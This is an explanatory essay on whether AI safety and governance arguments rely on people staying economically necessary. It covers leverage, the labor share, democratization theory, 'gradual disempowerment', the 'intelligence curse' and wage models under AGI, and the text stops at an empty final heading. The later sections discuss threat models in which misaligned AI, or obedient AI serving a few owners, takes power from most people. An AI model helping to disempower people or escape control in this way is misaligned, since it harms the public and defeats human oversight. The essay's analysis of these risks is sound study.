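# AI safety and governance arguments that assume people stay economically necessary

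## How being needed gives people power

People have a say over companies and governments partly because companies and governments depend on them. A firm needs staff and customers, and most states need taxpayers. When enough of these people stop working, buying or paying taxes, the firm or state may make concessions to get them to resume. Strikes and boycotts work this way. According to one account of European history, kings made a similar bargain when they let parliaments sit in return for taxes.

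Writers on AI safety (how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) and AI governance (how societies should direct the technology) often assume this dependence, sometimes without saying so. They expect an AI developer to listen to its engineers because it cannot build models without them, a company to behave well because its customers could leave, or a government to look after its citizens because taxes on their wages fund it. These expectations may be right today, but much of the AI industry aims to build machines that do the work people now do. If such machines did nearly all of it cheaply, many reasons to expect AI and its owners to stay under broad human control would disappear, while others would hold. Telling these reasons apart requires being precise about what it means to need people.

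### Being useful and being hard to replace

People are *economically necessary* to an actor when it would suffer large, lasting losses if they withdrew their labor, purchases or taxes. The actor can be a firm, a state or, in some scenarios, an AI system that runs its own affairs. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions from an actor by credibly threatening to withhold something it needs. Necessity usually comes before leverage but does not guarantee it. Enslaved workers on a sugar plantation were about as necessary to its owner as workers can be, but they had very little leverage because the owner met refusal with violence.

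Workers earn a wage by being useful, but they can do their employer much harm by leaving only if they are also necessary. A delivery driver who brings in $250 a day and earns $200 is useful to her employer, but if she quits and the firm has a new driver by the next morning, it loses only one day's margin, or $50. A technician who alone understands a refinery's control software may earn only somewhat more than the driver, yet if he walks out, the plant could stand idle for weeks.

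A simple inequality captures the difference. A target that looks only to its own costs will concede a demand only if

cost of conceding < loss per day of withdrawal × days needed to find a substitute.

Suppose a strike costs a firm $10 million a day, and the firm needs 60 days to recruit and train replacements. Refusing the strikers' demands would cost it $600 million, so they have a chance of winning anything cheaper than that, such as a pay deal worth $400 million. Now suppose AI agents could take over the work after one day. The firm would still lose $10 million that day, because the work is worth as much as before. But the most the strikers could hope to win would fall to $10 million, so the firm could easily refuse the $400 million deal.

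In real disputes, the right-hand side is a ceiling, and firms often refuse demands below it, for instance because they fear the next demand. If the strikers' savings run out after 20 days, the firm can wait them out, and the ceiling falls to $200 million. The ceiling rises if replacements cost more or do worse work, and falls if they cost less. It can possibly fall to zero, because the firm then saves money every day after the switch, and the strike has only sped up a change it already had reason to make.

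Workers can lose leverage while their jobs and pay stay the same. In the example with the one-day substitute, the firm employed the same people at the same pay right up to the strike. Wages and job counts didn't reveal the loss because they reflect only what an employer is doing now, while leverage depends on what it could do next.

### Three channels, and influence nobody has to exercise

People are needed as workers, consumers and taxpayers. Labor is the most familiar of the three, but the same comparison of daily losses with available substitutes applies to the others. A boycott costs a seller sales each day unless it can find other buyers. A tax revolt deprives a government of revenue, which it may be able to replace through means such as borrowing, other sources of income or collection by force.

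Most people shop and pay taxes out of what they earn by working, so if wages collapse, their power as consumers and taxpayers shrinks too unless they get money from somewhere else. This applies even to consumption, which looks like the strongest channel because consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. That figure comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) list returns on capital or land, transfers and benefits as other possible sources of income. They also reject the idea that an economy would stop working if people had no money to spend. Somebody or something has to use all output, they point out, but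 machines could in principle produce only for investment in more machines.

Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts require people to decide to act, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people also influence economies, states and cultures without trying to. They observe that these systems serve human wants tolerably well, and they distinguish two ways in which people keep them doing so. *Explicit influence* consists of deliberate attempts to steer the systems, such as voting, striking, boycotting, buying from firms whose values one shares, or giving to a cause. *Implicit influence* comes from the systems' reliance on human labor and thought. Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly because they want to be paid, and the customer can pay mostly because she too does work that others value. No one set out to make the coffee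 trade serve people, but it does because it depends on them at every stage.

The same reliance also limits how bad a system can get. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed atrocities, but those states still depended on people, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. They regard implicit influence as the more important of the two kinds, and as hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it absent. But this also means that nobody has measured its importance directly. The nearest available evidence comes from governments that are funded by oil and need little from their citizens.

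Explicit forms of influence, such as strikes and votes, differ in how directly they depend on people being needed. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, but election officials count a vote whether or not the voter has a job, buys anything or pays tax. If reliance on people fades, strikes weaken at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to weaken too, but showing this takes a longer argument about what keeps governments obedient to elections.

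### Degrees of intelligence abundance

*Intelligence abundance* is a state in which AI, with robots where needed, does nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. An economy could approach this state gradually, and how close it gets affects how much leverage people have.

In the mildest version, AI does most cognitive work, such as writing, programming, analysis and design. Some tasks stay with humans, perhaps because AI is unreliable at them or because the law requires a person's signature. The people who do those tasks may gain leverage for a while. An engineer who supervises a thousand AI agents can stop far more output by walking out than an engineer who writes code alone. Whether she can use that leverage depends on how many others could replace her.

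Once AI does all cognitive work, only people who do physical work, such as electricians, nurses and soldiers, still have leverage. Even their leverage may erode, because displaced office workers can retrain for these jobs and may need less training than their predecessors did if AI guides them step by step. That would make substitutes quicker to find. In the full version of this scenario, robots can do the physical work too, and the only people who still have scarce labor to withhold are those whose customers specifically want a human.

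Korinek and Juelfs give conditions that make parts of this exact. They write output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is labor and m is machines, counted in units that each cost one dollar to use. Labor is *perfectly substitutable* if, whatever the starting mix, some number of extra machines Δm could make up for having no workers at all:

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

This condition leaves out price. A machine that can do any job doesn't threaten wages if it costs a billion dollars. Labor is *strongly redundant* when the extra machines also cost less than keeping the workers alive, or Δm < c₀ℓ, where c₀ is one worker's subsistence. The second condition could be met long after the first. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if the cost of a replacement machine halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to fall from $1 billion to $1,000. Full intelligence abundance is close to strong redundancy. Economists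 disagree about whether people would still be worth employing at that point.

Korinek and Juelfs's third condition is the most useful for thinking about power. Labor is *weakly redundant* when the market wage falls below subsistence, which can happen even in an economy that cannot run without people. They imagine a worker who switches on the machines every morning. Nothing gets made without the worker, so labor is essential. But an additional worker adds almost nothing to output, and millions of people are available to do the job, so the wage falls below what a person needs to live.

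If that worker refuses to come in, the economy loses all its output, but only for the few minutes it takes to replace her, so by the inequality she has almost no leverage. If everyone on Earth refused, no substitute would ever be found, and humanity could demand nearly anything. People are necessary here only as a group, and they could gain leverage from this only if nearly everybody able to press the switch refused. An argument about AI therefore has to show not only that humans in general remain essential to production, but also which humans would refuse and what would stop others from taking their place.

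### What the labor share shows

The usual measure of how much an economy relies on workers is the *labor share*, the part of national income paid to people for work. In the United States, pay and benefits fell from 53.0 percent of gross domestic income in 2021 to 50.9 percent in 2025, according to annual figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. They were 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers.

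Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share much higher, at around 60 percent of GDP, and describe it as "remarkably stable" for over a century. Much of the gap between 60 and 50 percent comes from the income of the self-employed, which the Commerce Department's compensation figure leaves out. As Mullin (2019) explains in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*, business owners' income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their capital. A plumber with her own van, for example, earns both pay for her hours and a return on the van. In the second quarter of 2026, compensation was 50.4 percent of gross domestic income. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, put the income of proprietors and partnerships at another 6.7 percent. If all of that counted as pay for work, labor's share would be 57.1 percent.

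The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a measure that estimates how much of proprietors' income is pay for their work, by assuming that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. It covers only nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that the labor share on this measure was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series fell a further 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of roughly 52.4 percent.

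DiSalvo and York, who work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, object to headlines saying that labor's share of income is at a record low. Nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and almost 10 cents goes to taxes on production, imports and corporate profits before any household receives it. Excluding those, employees received 68.3 percent of private net income in the second quarter, compared with about 69 percent in the late 1940s and 75 percent in the 1970s. The objection has some force, since a new tariff, for instance, lowers labor's share of gross income without any machine replacing anyone. Still, workers' share is lower than in the 1970s by both the net and gross measures. AI is a poor explanation for most of that decline because, by DiSalvo and York's calculations, the largest jump in capital's share since 2000 came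 in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools.

All these series add up employers' payments to workers, so they don't measure leverage, which depends on how much employers would lose if people stopped working. In the on-switch economy, the labor share would be close to zero even though every product needed a person to press the switch. In the strike example, the one-day substitute cut the strikers' leverage by a factor of 60 before anyone's pay changed. The labor share is a better guide to the other two channels, buying and taxpaying, because it shows how much of each people can fund from their wages.

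### The necessity test

The *necessity test* is whether an argument about AI still holds if human labor, purchases and taxes are worth almost nothing to the party that people hope to restrain. An argument that fails the test relies on economic necessity. It may still be sound today, and may stay sound for decades if intelligence abundance arrives slowly or never, but its users ought to state the condition under which it would stop holding. An argument that passes relies on something other than necessity, which may turn out to be weak.

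*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that lawmakers treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and design checks and balances among all four. One table gives examples of the checks each actor has on the others. It lists consumer choice, labor strikes, reputational pressure and litigation as people's checks on enterprises.

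Strikes fail the test, as the inequality shows. Consumer choice also fails, because the test assumes that people's purchases hardly matter to the company. In practice, consumer choice might remain effective longer than strikes if people kept a large income from capital or benefits, but its strength would then come from whatever secured that income. The result for reputational pressure is mixed. A scandal usually hurts a company because customers leave or staff resign, and those losses would no longer put pressure on it. But a scandal can also lead a legislator to regulate the company or another firm to cancel a contract, and those threats may remain.

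Litigation passes the test because it does not depend on the plaintiff's economic value. A court can award damages to someone who has never worked for the company or bought anything from it, and the company pays because the state will otherwise seize its assets. This requires judges to keep hearing such cases and officials to keep enforcing the judgments, so litigation restrains companies only to the extent that people keep their influence over the state. The same table lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, jury nullification (a jury's refusal to convict under a law it rejects) and public opinion as sources of that influence. Voting passes for the same reason as litigation. Civil disobedience passes only in part, because some of its force has always come from the work that stops when people protest.

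Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognize that AI weakens workers. They describe software that sets pay and schedules faster than employees can organize, and one of their proposed remedies is to extend collective bargaining rights to cover management by algorithm. A legal right to bargain could survive intelligence abundance because it is set by statute. But it only requires employers to negotiate. Employers have usually settled because they faced the prospect of a strike, and a company that can replace its workforce overnight can negotiate without conceding anything.

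## The argument that people lose power when their labor loses value

Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts fail the necessity test one at a time. Several writers on AI make a broader claim: if people stopped being needed, most of what keeps companies, governments and cultures serving them would weaken together. The argument has four steps:

1. Institutions serve people tolerably well, in large part because they depend on people's work, spending, taxes and cooperation.
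2. AI will remove most of that dependence.
3. The other things that keep institutions in line, such as elections, courts, protest and the goodwill of the powerful, are too weak to do it alone or themselves depend on people being needed.
4. Institutions will therefore drift away from what people want, because those that stop spending on people will outcompete the rest.

Whether AI will end the dependence on human labor is mostly a question about technology and prices. Someone who expects it to can still deny that people would lose power, on the grounds that elections and courts would survive. Supporters of the argument therefore have to explain what keeps elections and courts going, and they do so with a theory of how people got the vote.

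### Why elites shared the vote

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled European parliaments gave votes to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did so because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. In *Our Argument* (2006), the same economists distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from *de facto* power, which comes from what a group can do to others by force. People without the vote sometimes have de facto power, when they organize and the army wavers, but it doesn't last, so they have reason to use it to demand something more durable than a payment.

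Suppose an elite earns $50 million a year in a country where nobody else can vote. This year the poor have a real chance of revolution, and nobody expects another chance for 20 years. The fighting would destroy so much that the poor would end up only $8 million a year better off, or $160 million over the 20 years, ignoring interest. The elite would lose all of the $1 billion it expected to earn in that time.

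The elite could offer the poor $20 million now. The poor would refuse, because $20 million is much less than $160 million and the elite would have no reason to pay again once the danger had passed. Twenty such payments would be worth $400 million, but nobody would believe a promise to make them. If the poor get the vote, they can set the tax themselves, so they no longer have to trust the elite. The poor accept the vote, and the elite loses $400 million instead of $1 billion.

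The elite can also respond with repression, an option the 2000 model leaves out. Robinson and Acemoglu's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005) includes it: elites may have to create democracy when repression is expensive enough and their promises are not credible. Suppose repression would cost $600 million over the 20 years, with $150 million in output lost while workers strike or sit in prison and $450 million spent to pay an army and keep it loyal. That is more than $400 million, so the elite concedes. A small concession might not be enough. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens may read it as weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and full democracy.

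Oddly, the model implies that the poor might never get the vote if they could threaten revolution every year. The elite could buy peace for a little over $8 million a year, and the poor would trust them to keep paying because they could revolt if the payments stopped. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state but didn't become a democracy until 1919, while Britain and France extended the vote.

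### From automation back to dictatorship

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied the theory to automation in 2021. In his view, industrialization made elites less afraid of voters, because factories are harder to divide up than estates and factory owners, unlike landlords, gain from publicly funded schools. Industrialization also made elites more afraid of refusing reform, because crowds gathered in cities, armies needed conscripts, and unrest in one place could disrupt a whole supply chain.

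Garfinkel expected automation to reverse both changes. If most people lived on welfare and a few lived on investments, demands for radical redistribution would grow, and the rich would get nothing back from spending on other people's education. Strikes would be pointless, and machines might put down protests better than police can. He described the present as a valley between industrialization and full automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy. He would bet against democracy surviving full automation, though he thought nobody could be confident about it.

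He also pointed out that nearly all states in the past 5,000 years were dictatorships, and that democracy has been common for only about 200. This is a reason not to treat democracy as the natural end point of history. But it is weaker evidence about the effects of automation, because nearly all of those dictatorships ruled farmers whose work they needed.

In the example, the elite refuses democracy once machines replace its soldiers. If machines take over only the economy, the elite no longer loses output to strikes and arrests, and the cost of repression falls from $600 million to $450 million. That is still more than the $400 million cost of democracy, so the elite concedes. But if machines also replace the soldiers, and repression then costs, say, $50 million, the elite will fight. It won't even pay for a German-style welfare state, since buying off a yearly threat would cost $160 million.

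With other numbers in the model, automating the economy would be enough by itself. But citizens in this model get their power from the threat to overthrow the government, which they can make even if nobody wants to hire them. So the model doesn't fail the necessity test the way a strike does. Garfinkel's prediction depends heavily on machines making repression cheap, and an economy could automate its offices and factories well before its police.

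For the prediction to come true, elites would also have to take the vote away, which is harder than never granting it. The 2000 model assumes that they can't. Acemoglu and Robinson later argued that democracy tends to last because parties and trade unions form around it and will fight to keep it, and because the majority may gain more control over the army. Their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* does allow for coups. In its model, the rich stand to gain more by ending a democracy the more it redistributes, and very unequal countries are the least likely to stay democratic. If income from AI went to a small group of owners, they would have a stronger motive to end democracy.

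How much the incentive for the rich to pay for a coup would grow depends on how much voters take from them. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues report that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality and does not uniformly reduce it after taxes. If voters take less than the model supposes, the incentive is weaker.

The theory also offers some hope, because it holds that people demand lasting institutions when they expect to lose the power they have now. Workers who expect AI to end their leverage could use that leverage now to win protections. However, elites who broke the institutions that nineteenth-century workers won risked another revolt, while protections won today might have to last through a period when revolt is no longer possible.

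### Other reasons the vote spread

British history fits fairly well with the theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolution. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." The Reform Act passed the next year, after two decades of riots. In the 1850s, when the threat had faded, the House of Commons was hostile to further reform. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Still, Grey was speaking to men who feared democracy, so his speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade them than of why he acted.

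Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations and accept that all probably played a part. They find the evidence from the United States more mixed. Each explanation implies a different forecast for AI.

One explanation for the spread of the vote is competition within the elite. In this account, a political faction that wanted more support extended the vote to people who would back it. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone's, so if this was the main reason the vote spread, elections could survive intelligence abundance for as long as rival elites kept settling their disputes through them. The danger would be that AI made one faction so strong that it no longer needed allies, which could happen even if workers were still in demand.

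Another explanation is that the Enlightenment changed the elite's values. In that case democracy depends on those values, and a fall in the price of labor does not directly threaten it. A third explanation is that the middle class drove reform, partly in the hope of shifting the future balance of power. This is less reassuring, because much of today's middle class lives on salaries that intelligence abundance would remove.

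Women's suffrage is hard to explain with the revolution theory, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. They suggest that women gained the vote as gender roles changed, and that the roles changed as women entered the workforce. If so, half the adult population got the vote without threatening a revolution. This could be evidence for the values explanation, but also for the view that political rights follow economic usefulness.

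### Who ends up with power, and could people get it back?

Three recent statements of the argument agree that people lose power when they stop being needed, but they disagree about who gains it.

Kulveit and colleagues think all humans may lose power when their labor loses value. They call this process *gradual disempowerment*, and competition drives it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets faster AI systems decide, and a state that insists on them falls behind its rivals. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, so when people lose power in the economy, they lose it in other areas too.

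Culture could drift as well. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves, such an ideology could outlast those communities.

Remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

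Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who introduced the term *intelligence curse* in 2025, expect the people who control AI labs, energy, land and government to end up with the power, at least for a while. They argue that powerful actors look after ordinary people because ordinary people bring in profits or taxes, and because they can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. When AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears, and spending on schools and welfare no longer earns a return. Drago and Laine compare this to what happens in states that live on oil.

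Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, raises concerns about very large private fortunes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that democracy is backstopped by the idea that the economy needs the population as a whole, and that without this leverage "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working." A small group could then control government policy through its wealth. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US GDP, equivalent to $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion.

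None of these accounts requires AI systems to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system can do its assigned job while the overall result moves away from what people want. Drago and Laine argue that obedient AI may even make things worse, because it gives its owner a workforce that never refuses. Amodei discusses AI that turns on humanity as a separate danger.

The accounts differ most on whether people could recover. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss effectively irreversible and potentially global, since people without money or influence would have little means of regaining them. Drago and Laine think strong institutions can prevent the curse, and that democracy probably has to be in place beforehand. They don't trust concessions won by the threat of revolt, because a regime can return to repression later, and AI would help it spot organizers early.

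Amodei is more optimistic. He proposes progressive taxation, a revival of large-scale philanthropy and a less political relationship between AI companies and government. He warns billionaires, on pragmatic grounds, that if they refuse to support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob." But the public can impose a tax only while it has power over the government, and he has just argued that it may lose that power. The warning might work now, but it would carry no threat once that power was gone, and philanthropy would then depend entirely on what the rich chose to give.

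### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment mostly restates two familiar dangers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions of the idea either rely on *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that don't pursue what people want from them, or end with a few humans holding the power.

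Davidson starts with income. If AI systems earn no wages, the money that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Humanity's share of income doesn't fall, although it becomes much more concentrated. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among systems that are easy to copy could push their pay down to the cost of running them, so they would have little to save. Governments could also tax them. Davidson thinks that as long as people have most of the money, they will have most of the say over which films, news and ideas succeed.

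He then questions how the people at the top could lose control. If their AI systems are aligned, presidents and chief executives will have truthful advisers who can warn them that they are about to be sidelined, and so few states and companies lead in AI that their leaders could reach an agreement. He guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

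This objection barely weakens the argument as it applies to most people. Davidson agrees that states lose their incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labor has no value. Someone with no wage and no shares is little better off because humans, rather than AI systems, run the country. The objection matters more for choosing remedies. Better alignment could stop AI systems from taking power for themselves, but it would not stop an owner from using perfectly obedient systems to take power.

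Three of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to the post. Jan Kulveit thought much of the dispute came from the word "aligned." He believes people can lose power without any misalignment if the word means that a system does what its developer wants and approves. He agrees that they can't if it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection, but that is a far higher standard.

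He also doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in what they do. Government AI systems might serve the state as an institution, with officials just approving what the systems decided, or they might serve a particular president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

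Another commenter pointed out that the kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up powers knowing what had happened to other monarchs. That history looks more like Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which elites concede power under threat, than like a gradual loss of power that nobody notices.

David Krueger's reply is the most damaging to Davidson's position, because it explains how informed leaders could still lose control. If researchers learn how to align AI but aligned systems are slower or more expensive, companies and states in a race may choose misaligned ones. Some leaders might even accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI can act without restriction. Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand over power to misaligned AI, but he counted this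 as a misalignment risk. Their remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the risk and partly about how fierce the competition would be.

David Duvenaud added that losing wages makes every other loss more serious. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

A later exchange in the thread suggests why the two dangers should be considered together. One commenter argued that if people stayed economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might stop short of catastrophe. A reply compared this to how terrible governments' dependence on people has limited the harm they do. That limit is not reliable, since the Khmer Rouge depended on Cambodians to grow rice, yet around a fifth or more of them died under its rule.

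Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a gradual process gives people time to see what is happening and they will have better AI to help them respond. This would be good advice if their ability to respond stayed constant. But people can lose leverage before their wages fall, so those who wait for visible damage may have little left to bargain with. If power is becoming concentrated among a few people, those best placed to stop it are also the ones who benefit from it.

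### Would people let it happen?

All of this assumes that people won't resist much. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this assumption makes gradual scenarios unrealistic. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, companies lobby, states race and culture shifts, while the public mostly watches.

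Jedlička describes several processes that could send events in another direction. People act on what they believe a technology will do to them, as depositors do when they start a bank run on a rumor. Those who lose jobs or autonomy may organize against AI, while those whose income depends on it may organize to defend it. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so neither has to follow the American path. *Social singularity* is Jedlička's term for the point when expectations of very powerful AI change politics so much that they redirect the technology, perhaps before such AI exists.

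This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment is the default everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect that people will win. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and says that a revolt might strengthen the existing order. National differences help only if countries that restrain AI can keep up with countries that don't, and Davidson and Krueger disagree on this same question about competition. Jedlička also criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution, but doesn't show that those forces would fail.

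The critique is strongest on timing, because people can resist while they still have power. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI while studios still needed them. Jedlička's own historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery from 1811, and the Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines from 1830. Neither group stopped the machines. But Acemoglu and Robinson list both among the unrest that led up to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to most of the rioters.

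## Whether gains from trade keep humans needed

If people lose power when AI stops depending on them, it matters whether AI ever will. The 200-year-old economic theory of *comparative advantage* gives a reason to doubt it. Under this theory, two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Some writers conclude that people will always have something to sell to AI, and a few have based AI safety proposals on that conclusion.

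### Trading with something better at everything

Suppose an AI can write 100 programs in an hour or use a robot to make 10 repairs to its servers, while a person can write one program or make one repair in that time. The AI is far better at both jobs, but it can still gain by hiring her. A repair takes the AI six minutes, in which it could have written 10 programs, while she gives up only one program to make the same repair. If the AI gives her five programs per repair, it gets the repair for three minutes' work instead of six, and she gets five programs for an hour's work instead of one.

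The *opportunity cost* of a job is what someone gives up by doing it. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs because her opportunity cost of a repair is one program and the AI's is ten. This doesn't change if the AI becomes a thousand times faster at both jobs, because it still gives up ten programs for each repair. The advantage disappears if the AI improves at repairs alone until it can do 100 an hour, because it then gives up one program per repair, as she does.

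The example leaves out what the person needs to live on. Her pay can't rise above 10 programs an hour, because at that price the AI may as well make the repair itself. If a day's food and rent cost 200 programs, eight hours' work at the highest possible wage covers only 80. Korinek and Juelfs point out that trade theory covers how best to use a given set of workers in each country, but not whether those workers produce enough to live on. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who expected human workers to be replaced, as farm horses were after the tractor arrived. A horse in 1950 still had a comparative advantage in something, but its work was often worth less than the cost of its hay.

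Amodei doubts that many of the trades would happen. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, he argues, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile. Once the AI in the example works a thousand times faster, hiring the person saves it about a fifth of a second per repair, far less than the time it would spend explaining which cable to replace.

Even where trade survives, it may give people little leverage. If the person stops work, the AI makes its own repairs and loses only the five programs an hour it gained by hiring her. That is also the most she can win by threatening to quit. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but that gain can be arbitrarily small.

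### When the price of computing sets wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. He describes an economy with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which he means the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is hours of human labor, Q is *compute* (computing power, plus the energy that physical jobs require) and α is the compute it takes to reproduce one hour of human work. If α is infinite, only people can do the job. Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

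He divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep rising unless the economy does ever more *bottleneck* work or values it ever more highly. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. *Supplementary* work, such as hospitality, literature, design and, he suspects, academic economics, can stay at its present level while everything else grows.

In the long run AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Comparative advantage doesn't require AI to leave some bottleneck jobs entirely to people. David Ricardo, who devised the theory, never showed that both sides must specialize. When one country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets the price at which they trade, and in this model AI is the large country. Suppose AI produced only energy and people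 made all the deliveries. As compute grew, the economy would have more and more energy but the same number of deliveries, so it would gain by moving some compute into deliveries.

If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skill, output ends up as

Y = A(Q + αH),

where H is the total hours people work and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, labor and compute can multiply each other's effect, so that an economy without workers produces nothing. Here they only add up. If all the workers left, output would fall by AαH and the machines would carry on producing the rest.

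An hour of work saves α units of compute, so it earns Aα, where A is the price of one unit. When only people do a supplementary job, they earn less than the compute that could replace them would cost, since employers would otherwise switch to compute. With H hours of work and Q units of compute, labor's share of income is αH/(Q + αH), which tends to zero as compute grows.

Machines might take decades to match the combined computing power of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers in 2023. If AGI needed as much compute as a brain, and the supply doubled every two years, machines would take about 33 years to catch up. It would take less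 time if AI needed less compute or if data centers were built faster. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which point labor's share of income would be too small to measure.

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, because otherwise they could do better by forming a separate economy and producing things the way they do today. This assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A community without AI would still need land and energy, and it would have to outbid AI for them.

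Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this kind of scarcity the main reason to expect very low wages. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology A, labor L, capital K (machines and buildings) and land W:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, wages fall by 90 percent if AI multiplies the effective workforce by 100 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages still fall by 60 percent because the amount of land is fixed. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he expects progress to hit physical limits eventually, since even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

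Restrepo answers that AGI would also expand the supply of land and energy, so the two economists disagree mainly about whether that supply can keep up with AI's demand. Neither expects comparative advantage to settle the question, and Barnett rejects it outright as a reason to be confident about wages.

### What an hour worth 50 cents can win

Suppose 50 cents of compute can reproduce an hour of someone's work. An employer who can buy that compute won't pay a person more than 50 cents an hour, so a 40-hour week brings in at most $20. Whether anyone could live on $20 a week depends on prices. Software and medical advice might cost next to nothing, but food and housing might stay expensive because they need land.

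At a wage of 50 cents an hour, the worker has no leverage, because if she quits, her employer spends on compute exactly what it saves on her wage. At 40 cents, the employer loses 10 cents an hour if she quits. If a million such workers went on strike for an eight-hour day, they would cost their employers $800,000 and give up $3.2 million in pay.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole workforce. If everyone in the simple version of Restrepo's economy stopped work, output would fall by exactly the amount of their wages, which employers would no longer have to pay. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

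However, these calculations assume that everyone has time to adjust, and real employers may not. Suppose the 50-cent worker runs a machine that loses $1,000 for every hour it stands idle, and an AI system takes two days to set up in her place. If she quit without notice, her employer would lose $48,000, about what she could earn in 48 years of full-time work. A mass walkout might also leave data centers short of capacity and push up the price of compute. People could therefore keep some leverage after their wages collapsed, as long as replacing them took time.

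### Why people might stay needed

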